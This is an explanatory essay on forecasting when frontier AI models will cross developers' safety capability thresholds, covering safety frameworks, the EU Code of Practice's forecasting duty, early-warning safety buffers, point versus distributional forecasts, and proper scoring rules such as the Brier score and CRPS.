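# Forecasting when AI models will cross developers' safety thresholds

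## What are AI safety thresholds, and why forecast when they will be crossed?

An AI safety threshold, or capability threshold, is a level of AI ability, set in advance, at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. This policy, called a safety framework, is a public document in which the developer names the abilities that could do severe harm, explains how it will test for them and commits to a response for each. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023, and an older edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such a policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, dates back to September 2023.

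The crossing date is the date on which a model first meets a capability threshold. Developers, regulators and outside researchers try to forecast crossing dates because safeguards take months to build and have to be ready when the model is. A forecast can change the date it predicts, because the people who read it often decide when to train and release the next model. In this respect, forecasting crossing dates is harder than ordinary technology forecasting.

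### One threshold in detail

For example, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a threshold that covers biological weapons. The worry is mostly about people who want to cause mass casualties but lack the training. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy set the threshold at a model that gives significant help to people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, in making or obtaining and then using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, announced in May 2026, sets a similar threshold at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices who are trying to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the same novice could have managed using the tools of 2021.

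When a model crosses a safety threshold, its developer takes on new obligations. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes the company's own, which include tighter internal access, stronger protection for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run), monitoring of use, rapid response, and testing by people who try to break the safeguards. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies, gives a fuller list, sorted by deadline. Before developing a model that reaches the biological threshold, the company needs security that would stop most attackers from stealing the weights. Before releasing the model to outsiders, it needs identity checks for users who want advanced chemistry and biology help, monitoring for misuse, training that makes the model refuse, and filters on the model's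 inputs and outputs. It must also verify that thousands of hours of attempts turn up no universal jailbreak, a single trick that gets past the safeguards generally.

So a threshold is a conditional promise with a deadline attached: if a model can do this, these protections come before that step.

The leading companies' models have probably already passed this threshold. METR notes that, as a precaution, the developers of three 2025 models, Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, treated them as possibly past it. Higher thresholds remain to be forecast. A model would reach OpenAI's next biological tier if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or if it could, when connected to laboratory equipment, complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle for a biological threat with no human involved. Other thresholds concern cyberattacks, manipulation, loss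 of human control, and automated AI research. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in July 2026.

### Why testing alone leaves a gap

Forecasts are useful even when developers test their models, because thorough testing happens only at intervals. In the first version of its framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test each time effective compute (roughly, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) had grown sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers adapt a trained model. Under the current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company does a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external release. It fully assesses later versions of the same model only if their abilities have grown enough to undermine the original case that the risk was acceptable,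 though it runs lighter checks after rounds of further training. METR's template suggests light tests at every doubling of effective compute, among other occasions.

A model can cross a threshold between any two of these. It can even do so without further training, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model, such as better prompts or software that lets it use tools. OpenAI therefore treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model may do in the world.

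Safeguards also take time to build and test. If the jailbreak check in METR's list means 3,000 hours of work, that check alone would take ten testers, each working forty hours a week, seven and a half weeks. If they find a universal jailbreak in week seven, engineers have to repair the safeguard and much of the testing starts over. Protection against theft requires changing who in the company can access which computers, which probably takes at least as long.

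Forecasts matter more for preventing theft than for making public releases safe. If a test shows that a model has crossed a threshold, the developer can hold the release until the safeguards are done, so a poor forecast costs it revenue but should do no other harm. OpenAI commits to not deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds the acceptable level, and Google DeepMind requires an internal review of the remaining risk before external deployment. But a model can be stolen before it is released, so delaying the release protects much less against theft. This is why METR's security requirement applies before development, and a developer can follow such a rule only by predicting what a model will be able to do before the model exists.

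Waiting also makes the promise harder to keep. A company whose safeguards are five months from ready, with a competitor about to launch, has a motive to decide that its existing safeguards are good enough. Google DeepMind's framework leaves some room for that judgment, because the company may consider whether other public models are similarly capable and less well protected when it weighs whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

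### Early-warning tests and the size of the margin

Google DeepMind aims to get warning before a model reaches one of its capability thresholds, which it calls "critical capability levels". Its "early warning evaluations" estimate how close a model is to a critical capability level, and for each level the company sets an "alert threshold" that a model should reach first. The distance between the two is the "safety buffer". When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical capability level, with outside experts if needed, and draw up a response plan, which in most cases centres on safeguards. If they judge that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may simply be to move the alert threshold.

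Nobody has to name a date under this scheme, which is its attraction. But somebody has to decide how big the buffer is, and the decision cannot come from measurement alone. Suppose a test measures the relevant ability on a scale, and let

- r be the speed of progress, in points per month,
- D be the number of months between tests,
- L be the number of months it takes to build the safeguards.

In the worst case a model sits just under the alert threshold on the day of a test. The developer learns nothing until the next test, D months later, and then needs L months more. For the safeguards to be ready in time, the buffer m has to cover all the progress made over both periods:

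m ≥ r × (D + L)

In a hypothetical example, the threshold is 80 points, scores rise by 3 points a month, tests run every three months, and safeguards take five months to put in place. The buffer has to cover eight months of progress, so it must be at least 3 × 8 = 24 points, which puts the alert at 56. If scores instead rise by 6 points a month, a model that scores just under 56 on one test will score about 74 on the next and cross 80 a month later. Work on the safeguards starts only after that second test, so they will be ready four months too late.

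The developer chooses D, and its engineers can estimate L. But r refers to the coming months, so choosing a value for it means making a forecast. Google DeepMind's framework reflects this by allowing the company to test more often or adjust its alerts "if the rate of progress suggests our safety buffer is no longer adequate". The alert threshold also involves a forecast, because it is meant to flag that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment.

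A single best guess for r is not enough either. If there is a one-in-ten chance that progress runs at 6 points a month or faster, a 24-point buffer can fail about one time in ten. Doubling the buffer to 48 points covers progress of 6 points a month, but it lowers the alert to 32 points, where models that are far from dangerous set it off. Staff who have investigated several such alarms may start to take them less seriously. How many false alarms to accept depends on how likely fast progress is, which an early-warning test cannot measure.

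Google DeepMind also writes in its document that it cannot always anticipate which safeguards will suit models beyond the current frontier, and that it may settle the specifics only when a model reaches the level. Waiting is sensible because it helps avoid building protections against the wrong threat, but some of the design work then falls inside L, so the buffer has to be larger.

### Who has to forecast

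In the European Union, some developers have committed to putting a forecast in writing. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission drafted the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) as one way to meet those duties. Signing is voluntary. Wikipedia's article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI among the signatories; xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta had declined to sign as of January 2026. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties through its AI Office (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, 2026). The office can demand documents,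 run its own evaluations and request corrective measures.

Measure 1.1(2)(c) of the Code's safety chapter, whose English text appears on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, requires signatories to forecast when their models will cross capability thresholds, which the Code calls "systemic risk tiers". For each systemic risk for which a company has defined tiers, its framework must estimate when the company expects to have a model that goes beyond the highest tier its current models have reached. These estimates "may consist of time ranges or probability distributions" and "may take into account aggregate forecasts, surveys, and other estimates produced with other providers". They "will be supported by justifications, including underlying assumptions and uncertainties".

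Signatories commit to giving an estimate and justifying it, but using a range or a distribution is optional. A company that gave a single year, with a page of reasons and caveats, would seem to have complied. The measure also contains no test of accuracy. However, signatories undertake to keep this information up to date, and every framework update comes with a version number, a date and a changelog explaining what changed and why. An official who kept the successive versions could reconstruct how a company's estimates had changed and use that record in scoring them.

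The threshold being forecast is always the next tier above the company's own best model, so it changes each time one of the company's models crosses it, but not when a rival's model crosses a threshold.

METR's template shows what a good forecast might look like. In the August 2025 version, the section on timelines has a sentence with two blanks, one for the probability of developing models beyond the current highest tier and one for the number of months within which that would happen. Below it are spaces for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, and for the justification, assumptions and sources of uncertainty. The 10th percentile is the date by which the company thinks there is a 10% chance that the crossing will have happened, and the 50th is the date by which it thinks the chances are even. The company is meant to repeat this for each risk. The Code requires an estimate for each risk that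 has tiers, along with the justification, assumptions and uncertainties, but it doesn't require a stated probability or percentiles. A revision from METR (2025) also uses the forecast as a safeguard, by adding a higher cyberattack tier under which the company tells government cybersecurity agencies about a model's projected abilities before development begins.

Companies' public documents contain less detail. OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary of the framework it keeps under the Code. The summary includes descriptions and examples of each tier, but no dates when OpenAI expects the tiers to be crossed. Google DeepMind's framework has no expected dates for its capability levels either. Both companies may still have met their duty, because signatories give their framework to the AI Office and that version may well include the estimates. But outsiders cannot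 check those forecasts against events.

The Code's signatories met on 27 March 2026 to discuss combining companies' forecasts. Pooling would draw on what each company knows about its own unreleased models, which the others cannot see, and would dilute any one company's optimism or caution. But companies define their thresholds differently. OpenAI compares a novice's prospects with what they would be using the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind asks whether people with low to medium resources gain enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. A model could meet one definition but not the other, so an average of the two companies' dates would not predict any particular event. Martino Lena complains more generally that the AI Office's enforcement relies on definitions it has little power over and cannot easily compare.

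Even with a shared definition, averaging might give the wrong figure. A government preparing for misuse wants to know when the first model will cross, whoever makes it. If five companies each have a 20 per cent chance of crossing within a year, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. The true figure would probably be lower, because the companies use similar methods and hardware and their chances are therefore linked, but it would still be well above the 20 per cent average. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the signatories' taskforce spent its fourth meeting, on 17 July, on other matters, including how to monitor models after release.

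Regulators could also make forecasts. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter urged this when the Code came out in July 2025, and asked for a foresight unit with technical staff. They expected the Code's systemic-risk duties to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, and they worried that it was "nobody's job" inside the AI Office to follow frontier AI development and work out what it meant for the office. Without such a unit, the office has to rely largely on the companies' own estimates of when they will have to give the public stronger protection.

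### Two difficulties with any such forecast

A point forecast gives a single date and leaves out how sure the forecaster is. Suppose two companies both name March 2028 for their next biological threshold. One is nearly certain the crossing will fall between January and May of that year. The other thinks March 2028 is the middle of a range from summer 2027 to 2032. If the safeguards take nine months, the first company can begin in spring 2027, but the second should begin in autumn 2026 because it sees a real chance of an early crossing. A distributional forecast, which assigns a probability to every possible crossing date, would show this difference, and so would the three percentiles in METR's template.

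The other difficulty is that people act on forecasts. Suppose an outside group publishes an 80 per cent chance that a company's next model will cross a threshold within six months. The company's managers respond by delaying training until the safeguards are ready, and six months pass with no crossing. The forecast looks poor, though it may have been right about what would have happened if nobody had read it, and publishing it had the effect the public would want. A forecast can also speed up development, if a competitor or the company's own investors read the same 80 per cent as a sign that a valuable capability is close and push to reach it sooner.

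A performative forecast is one whose publication changes the probability of what it predicts. Let q be the published probability of a crossing and f(q) the actual probability once everyone has reacted. Publishing a forecast can't change the chance of an eclipse, but it may change the chance of a crossing by a given date. If the chance of a crossing starts at 80 per cent and falls by half a point for every point in the published forecast, then f(q) = 0.8 − 0.5q. Publishing 80 per cent would lower the actual chance to 40 per cent, and publishing 40 per cent would raise it back to 60. The forecast and the outcome agree only at about 53 per cent. This value is a fixed point, meaning a forecast that is still accurate after people have reacted to it. No forecaster knows f nearly this precisely. The forecasts that the EU Code calls for also come from the companies themselves, which set the pace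 of their own training. A recital in the Code partly reflects this by treating the information companies submit about future developments as "subject to change". Developers sometimes warn the public in advance about their next models too, and a company that has announced a coming crossing can still decide to postpone it.

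## Should the forecast be a single date or a probability distribution?

Forecasters can reduce a spread of possible crossing dates to a single date in several ways, and the results can be years apart.

### What a single date can mean

The mode is the most likely date. The median is the date by which the crossing has an even chance of having happened. The mean is the average of the possible dates, weighted by probability. On a symmetrical bell curve, all three coincide. The distribution of crossing dates is lopsided, because a crossing that has not happened yet cannot come earlier than today, but it can come decades late if research stalls or the money runs out. This long tail of late dates pulls the mean later, moves the median less and leaves the mode near the early end.

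A company might put its median for the crossing at 18 months from now and its 10th percentile at 6 months. If its beliefs follow a log-normal curve, a common choice for delays that has a long late tail, the mode is about 9 months and the mean about 26. The crossing then has about a one-in-five chance of coming before the mode and a two-in-three chance of coming before the mean. The company could honestly give the mode, median or mean as its single date. The mean becomes infinite if there is any chance that no model ever crosses the threshold, but the median stays finite as long as that chance is below one half.

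Readers can mistake a single date for a firm prediction, as many did with the title of *AI 2027*. That scenario, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), described how AI companies might automate their own research and build superhuman AI by the end of 2027. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their "modal (most likely) year" at publication and that their medians were "somewhat longer". *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a post from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, gives two of those medians for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At publication, Daniel Kokotajlo's was 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. Scott Alexander, another co-author, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which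 would mean there was roughly one chance in five that events would move at least that fast.

Kokotajlo's median was originally 2027. It moved to 2028 while the team was still writing, but they kept the story set in 2027, partly because changing the date would have required a lot of rewriting.

In early 2026 several newspapers, including the Guardian and the Independent, reported that the forecast had moved back. The AI Futures Project objected that they had compared the old mode with the output of a new computer model, run with Lifland's median settings, and mistaken the result for Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2028 to the end of 2030, but anyone who counted from 2027, the year in the title, would have overstated the change by about a year.

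The new model's output was not strictly a median either. If a forecaster sets every input to its middle value and runs the model once, the resulting date can differ a lot from the median of many runs with varied inputs. Suppose a crossing needs three successive breakthroughs. Each has a 50% chance of arriving within 6 months of the one before, and the monthly chance stays constant. Adding the three medians gives 18 months, but the median of the total is about 23, because a delay in one stage can be much longer than any time saved in another.

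### When safeguards should be ready

A developer with a full distribution still has to choose one date by which its safeguards should be ready. The best choice is usually none of the three dates above, because being late and being early are not equally bad.

Let s be the date on which the safeguards are ready and T the crossing date. If the safeguards are early, each month costs a: the company pays for protections that it doesn't need yet, and perhaps irritates legitimate users with them. If they are late, each month costs b, because a dangerous model exists without protection. Writing E for the average over everything that might happen, the expected cost is

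C(s) = a × E[max(T − s, 0)] + b × E[max(s − T, 0)]

Now suppose the managers consider moving s slightly later. If the crossing comes after s, they save a for each month of delay. If it comes before s, they pay an extra b. Let F(s) be the probability of a crossing before s. The rate at which the expected cost changes is then

dC/ds = b × F(s) − a × (1 − F(s))

While s is early, F(s) is small and waiting saves money on average. As s moves later, F(s) rises until the two terms balance, and after that further delay costs more than it saves. The balance comes where

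F(s) = a / (a + b)

If being a month late is nine times as bad as being a month early, then a / (a + b) is 1/10, and the safeguards should be ready at the 10th percentile of the crossing date. For the company above, that is 6 months from now. If the safeguards take 9 months to build, work should have begun 3 months ago. A manager who looked only at the median of 18 months would think work could wait another 9 months.

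The table shows how the answer changes with the cost ratio, using the same company's log-normal curve.

| Cost of a month late ÷ cost of a month early | Percentile to aim for | Safeguards ready in | Work should start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50th | 18 months | in 9 months |
| 3 | 25th | 10 months | in 1 month |
| 9 | 10th | 6 months | 3 months ago |
| 19 | 5th | 4.4 months | 4.6 months ago |
| 99 | 1st | 2.5 months | 6.5 months ago |

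The median is the right target only when being late is as bad as being early, which is surely not the case for biological weapons or stolen model weights. Nobody knows precisely how much worse being late is, but a rough estimate is often sufficient. A company that believes it is at least three times as bad should begin within a month.

A company that is three months behind still has good reason to start today. At a ratio of nine, the ideal readiness date has an expected cost of about 22a. If the company starts today and finishes in month 9, the expected cost is about 23a, with roughly a 21 per cent chance that the crossing comes first. If it waits the 9 months that the median appears to allow before starting, the expected cost is about 47a.

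The formula assumes that losses build up evenly month by month. Model theft doesn't fit this assumption, because a company can't take back a stolen copy, and being a single day late could cause much of the damage. This kind of one-off loss makes the best readiness date even earlier. The formula also treats the crossing date as fixed, although a developer can sometimes postpone it by delaying training.

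### Why "best guess" is an incomplete question

In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) examines what goes wrong when people ask for a single number without saying whether they want the mean, the median or something else. He simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price by three imaginary forecasters. A "statistician" knew the process that generated the prices and always forecast the true mean for that day, an "optimist" always said 5, and a "pessimist" always said 0.05. The statistician won easily when Gneiting graded the forecasts by squared error. Under absolute error, the pessimist narrowly beat her, with an average error of 0.96 to her 0.97. When Gneiting divided each error by the forecast, the optimist came first.

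The statistician's forecasts lost on measures other than squared error because she reported the mean. The mean minimizes expected squared error, but a forecaster who wants the lowest expected absolute error should report the median. Prices in the simulation had a long upper tail, much like crossing dates, so the mean was more than twice the median. When Gneiting let a forecaster with the same knowledge choose the best answer for each measure, that forecaster matched the statistician on squared error and beat her on the others.

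The mode suits a grading method that counts a forecast as right if it falls within, say, three months of the event and wrong otherwise. The best forecast is then the middle of the six-month window with the highest probability. For the company above, that is about 9 months from now, close to its mode. If errors in one direction are worse, as in the readiness calculation, the best forecast is a percentile. Gneiting's formula for this case is the cost function above divided by a + b.

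Anyone who asks for a point forecast therefore has to say in advance either which quantity they want, such as the median or the 10th percentile, or how errors will be scored. Gneiting argues that without either, asking for "some" forecast and grading it with "some" measure is not meaningful. He quotes the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who noticed that surveys ask professional forecasters for a "best prediction" without defining "best", so some may report means, others medians or modes, and others a percentile that depends on which errors they most want to avoid.

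The EU Code asks companies for "estimates of timelines", but a single date is ambiguous unless the company says which percentile it represents. A cautious company might send the AI Office the date it plans around, which could be its 10th percentile, while a less cautious one sends its median. If both wrote "early 2028", the cautious company would be expecting a much later crossing than the other. The AI Office could fix this by adding one sentence that asks companies to state the percentile, without requiring a full distribution.

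### The case for something simpler

A distribution is harder to use than a date. Managers can put a date in a project plan, and journalists can check whether it has passed. Few people can say what they would do differently if a probability rose from 12 to 17 per cent.

Readers may misunderstand a single date, which makes its ease of use less valuable. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay on planning under uncertainty about AI, takes Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026 as its example. The distribution peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27 per cent chance that AI matching top experts would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80 per cent interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. According to the essay, almost everyone would hear "4 years" as roughly three to five, and most people treat a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining" that nothing has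 happened. Even a well-informed forecaster can miss a named year most of the time, so one miss is weak evidence against them. The firm date developers need is the readiness date, which they can derive from the distribution and hold their engineers to.

The case for scenarios is stronger, because they show how a crossing might come about. In the 2027 scenario, China steals the leading company's model weights early that year, before AI has fully taken over research, and the theft makes it harder for the company to slow down. A reader responsible for security can learn from this which protection has to come first, which a distribution of dates can't show. In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, Lifland added that a story reaches people who would never finish an abstract argument, and that a concrete claim gives critics something to disagree with.

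Concrete milestones also let the group check its forecast before 2027, which a bare date would not have allowed. In August 2026 its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that AI was advancing at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace.

But every added detail makes a scenario less likely to come true, as Lifland acknowledged. He and his co-authors had to give their fictional AI specific goals, for instance, and he recalled thinking that the ones they picked had perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance of being right. Choosing the most likely event at every step doesn't solve this. Lifland gave the example of a drastic event with a 3 per cent chance each month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome would never include it, but the chance of at least one such event over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52 per cent.

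Scenarios also take a long time to revise, whereas a forecaster can change a probability distribution in an afternoon. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months of new evidence.

In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make the strongest argument for putting scenarios first. They recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios rather than as "point estimates to optimize around". They note that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They also recommend that planners name in advance the events that should prompt them to revisit a plan, such as an AI completing a software project of several weeks on its own. Scenarios work well for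 deciding which emergencies deserve a plan, but they help less in deciding how much to spend and when, because those decisions depend on the probability of an early crossing. A developer might use a scenario to choose its safeguards and a distribution to schedule them. Central banks already publish ranges and scenarios together.

A more troubling objection is that people are bad at stating their own uncertainty. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, mostly in the form of 90 per cent intervals. Carlini (2025) could tell that the intervals were too narrow even before the outcomes were known. One question asked what percentage of the other entrants the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. Anyone unsure could have answered 0 to 100, but people gave ranges so narrow and so far apart that at most half of them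 could contain the correct answer, whatever it turned out to be.

At most half the respondents could have been right whatever the outcome, so the result can't be blamed on a surprise that caught everyone, as a group's bad miss on one question normally can. If their stated 90 per cent confidence had been accurate, nine in ten would have been right on average. Carlini found the same overconfidence on his other questions. His respondents were volunteers rather than trained forecasters, so company staff with internal data may do better, though people who know a subject well may still misjudge how often they are wrong about it.

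Overconfidence is most harmful at the early end of the distribution, which a developer uses to set its readiness date. Suppose the company's 80 per cent interval, from 6 to 54 months, really has only a 50 per cent chance of containing the crossing date. If the median and type of curve stay the same, the true 10th percentile is about 2 months from now rather than 6, and work on the safeguards should have begun about 7 months ago rather than 3.

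A point forecast does not avoid this problem, because each reader has to guess the uncertainty. Readers can at least test a stated interval against events and widen it. Forecasters sometimes widen their own. One author of the August update, for example, thought the group's model was too confident in giving a 70 per cent chance of automated coding by January 2030 and nearly 90 per cent by January 2035, and cut these to 60 and 80. Both cuts make a late arrival more likely. A developer correcting for overconfidence also has to raise the chance of a very early crossing, which is easier to forget because developers dislike announcing that they may already be late.

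### Which format serves which decision

A developer, a regulator and a budget office could all draw on the same beliefs and still want them in different forms.

The simplest useful form is the probability of crossing by a stated date. It suits decisions with a fixed date, such as whether to begin a training run in June. It also makes the readiness rule easy to apply. If the current safeguards programme will finish in 9 months, managers need only the probability of a crossing before then. For the company above, that probability is 21 per cent, which exceeds the 10 per cent that a cost ratio of nine allows, so managers should speed up the work or postpone training. Officials can use the same form for periods that matter to them. Forethought divides Kokotajlo's distribution by US presidential terms and gets 28 per cent for the current term, 35 for the next, 13 for the one after and 24 for everything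 later. Planning only for the most likely term would mean ignoring the 28 per cent chance that the change comes sooner.

The weakness of this form is that the probability depends on the date in the question. A company that chooses its own date could pick one so close that the probability is reassuringly small. A forecast for June also gives readers little information about September.

Publishing three percentiles, as in METR's template, leaves the company no such choice and serves several readers at once. Engineers can aim for the 10th percentile if being late is nine times as bad as being early. The 50th is a fair summary for the public, provided the other two appear beside it. The 90th shows how long temporary measures might have to last. But someone who considers being late 99 times as bad needs the 1st percentile, which isn't among the three. To estimate it, an analyst has to assume a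 curve that fits the three points. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) fitted curves this way in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, their survey of 2,778 AI researchers. They collected three points from each person for each milestone, fitted a gamma distribution (another lopsided curve), and averaged the curves.

Smooth curves may also be a poor fit for crossing dates, because abilities tend to arrive with new models. Suppose a company plans to release one model in 4 months and its successor in 16, and thinks each has a 40 per cent chance of being the first to cross a threshold. Its 10th percentile is 4 months and its median is 16. A smooth curve drawn through those points would put much of its probability on months 6 to 12, when the company thinks a crossing is very unlikely. On this schedule, safeguards ready in month 6 would be hardly more useful than safeguards ready in month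 15.

Only a full distribution shows a gap like that. It also lets each reader apply their own cost ratio, and a government needs it to combine companies' forecasts and estimate when the first company will cross. Calculating the mean requires the full distribution too. If a regulator pays for extra monitoring every month until the crossing, its expected bill is the monthly cost times the mean, so for the smooth curve above it should budget for 26 months rather than 18. A distribution takes more work to produce and introduces some false precision, since few forecasters can tell a 2 per cent chance from a 4 per cent chance.

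The form of the question can also change the answer. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents how many years it would take for the probability of a milestone to reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent, and asked the other half for the probability that it would happen within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the 50 per cent date was 17 years away using the first version and 34 years away using the second. Earlier surveys found a gap in the same direction. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight.

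The effect may be smaller for thresholds only a year or two away, but it is a reason to ask every company the same question. If one reports percentiles and another reports probabilities by fixed dates, some of the difference between their forecasts may come from the format alone. The AI Office could also ask each company for both the three percentiles and the probability of a crossing before its safeguards are due. If a company's 10th percentile is 6 months and its safeguards are due in 9 months, a probability below 10 per cent would contradict its percentiles, and officials could ask the company to explain the discrepancy.

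## How is a forecast of a crossing date scored?

A scoring rule turns a probability forecast and an outcome into a number. The rules below all give penalties, so lower scores are better. Scores let people compare forecasters, and a well-chosen scoring rule gives each forecaster a reason to report what they believe.

We assume for now that publishing a forecast does not change when the crossing happens. This is often false for AI thresholds, and even proper scoring rules can then fail to reward honest forecasts.

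### Scoring a yes-or-no question

The simplest question is whether a model will cross a threshold by a stated date. Let p be the stated probability, and let y be 1 if the crossing happens by that date and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score, which dates from 1950, is

Brier = (p − y)²

A forecaster who says 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the crossing happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 every time. (Some writers also add the squared error for "no", which doubles every score, so it is worth checking which version a published figure uses.)

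The Brier score is proper, and the proof is short. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is q but reports p. The score they expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster controls only (p − q)², which is zero if they report q and positive if they report anything else. Reporting q, the probability they actually believe, is therefore the only way to get the best expected score.

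Some sensible-looking formulas fail this test. If the penalty were the distance between p and y, a forecaster who believed the chance was 30 per cent would expect a penalty of 0.3(1 − p) + 0.7p = 0.3 + 0.4p. This is lowest at p = 0, so the forecaster would do best by reporting a chance of zero.

The other term in the proof, q(1 − q), is the expected penalty for even a perfect forecaster. It is 0.25 for an event with a 50 per cent chance and about 0.01 for an event with a 1 per cent chance. A company whose next threshold is years away will tend to get better Brier scores than a company about to cross one, even if both know their chances exactly. Under the EU Code each signatory forecasts its own next tier, so ranking the companies by Brier score would partly rank them by how far they are from their next tiers.

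Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn that scores are directly comparable only when forecasters have faced the same situations. Meteorologists try to correct for difficulty by comparing each score with that of a simple reference forecast, but the resulting "skill score" is generally not proper, so forecasters can gain by reporting something other than what they believe. For the Brier score, this gain fades as independent forecasts accumulate, but it can still matter when a company has made only three or four. It is safer to have several forecasters answer the same questions on the same day.

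The logarithmic score is the main alternative to the Brier score:

Log score = −ln p if the crossing happens, and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't

The logarithmic score is also proper. A forecaster who believes the probability is q but reports p expects a penalty of −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). The slope of this expression, −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero only at p = q. The two scores differ most when a forecaster is almost certain and wrong. The table shows the penalties when a crossing happens that the forecaster thought unlikely.

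| Stated chance of a crossing | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.810 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.9 |
| 0% | 1 | infinite |

If an event happens, having given it a probability of 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent adds only 0.018 to the Brier score but 2.3 to the logarithmic score. That is a good reason to prefer the logarithmic score for a biological threshold, where a tenfold difference in a small probability can decide whether a precaution is justified. But a single event can dominate a forecaster's average. A forecaster who once gives zero probability to something that then happens has an infinitely bad average, however good their other forecasts are.

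### Scoring a whole distribution

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, extends the Brier score to a full distribution of crossing dates. Let F(z) be the forecaster's probability that the crossing happens by month z, and let T be the month in which it does happen. For every z there is a yes-or-no question: has the crossing happened by now? The CRPS adds up the Brier scores for all of these questions:

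CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{T ≤ z})² dz

The term 1{T ≤ z} equals 1 from the crossing onwards and 0 before it. An honest answer minimizes each expected Brier score, so an honest distribution minimizes their expected total, which makes the CRPS proper as well.

Suppose Forecaster A names month 12, and Forecaster B spreads probability evenly over months 0 to 24. For A, F jumps from 0 to 1 at month 12, while for B, F(z) = z/24 over those months.

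If the crossing comes at month 12, A is exactly right at every moment and scores 0. B's score has two equal parts, one for the probability B gave to a crossing before month 12 and one for the probability B gave to a crossing after it:

∫₀¹² (z/24)² dz + ∫₁₂²⁴ (1 − z/24)² dz = 1 + 1 = 2

If the crossing comes at month 6, A is completely wrong from month 6 to month 12 and scores 6. B scores

∫₀⁶ (z/24)² dz + ∫₆²⁴ (1 − z/24)² dz = 0.125 + 3.375 = 3.5

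A single date is scored as if the forecaster were certain of it, so its CRPS is the number of months between that date and the event. A scores better than B only if the crossing comes within about 2.2 months of month 12. If B's beliefs are correct, the chance of this is 18 per cent, and A's CRPS averages 6 months over all the possible crossing dates, compared with 4 for B.

The width of the distribution should match what the forecaster knows. A forecaster with good reason to expect the crossing between months 11 and 13 could spread the probability evenly over those two months. That would score 0.17 for a crossing at month 12, far better than B's 2, and 5.7 for a crossing at month 6. A single outcome is weak evidence of whether the width was right, because A's perfect score at month 12 could be luck.

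The logarithmic score also works for dates if the forecaster gives a smooth curve. The penalty is then −ln f(T), where f(T) is the height of the curve at the crossing date. But this score gives no credit for being close, so a forecaster who put all the probability a week away from the crossing does as badly as one who put it ten years away. Gneiting and Raftery also describe a forecasting contest in which entrants could improve their scores by adding artificial spikes to their curves at the particular values the outcome could take. Forecasters may be able to use the same trick on crossing dates if crossings coincide with model releases. The CRPS avoids both problems, and it is measured in months, which makes it easier to explain to managers.

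### Thresholds that nobody has crossed

On the day of a review, many thresholds will still be uncrossed. T is then unknown, so nobody can calculate the full CRPS. Medical statisticians face the same difficulty when a study ends before some of the patients have had a relapse. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, solve it by cutting off the forecast at the same point as the observation. If the review takes place in month c, the score becomes

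CRPS up to c = ∫₀ᶜ (F(z) − 1{T ≤ z})² dz

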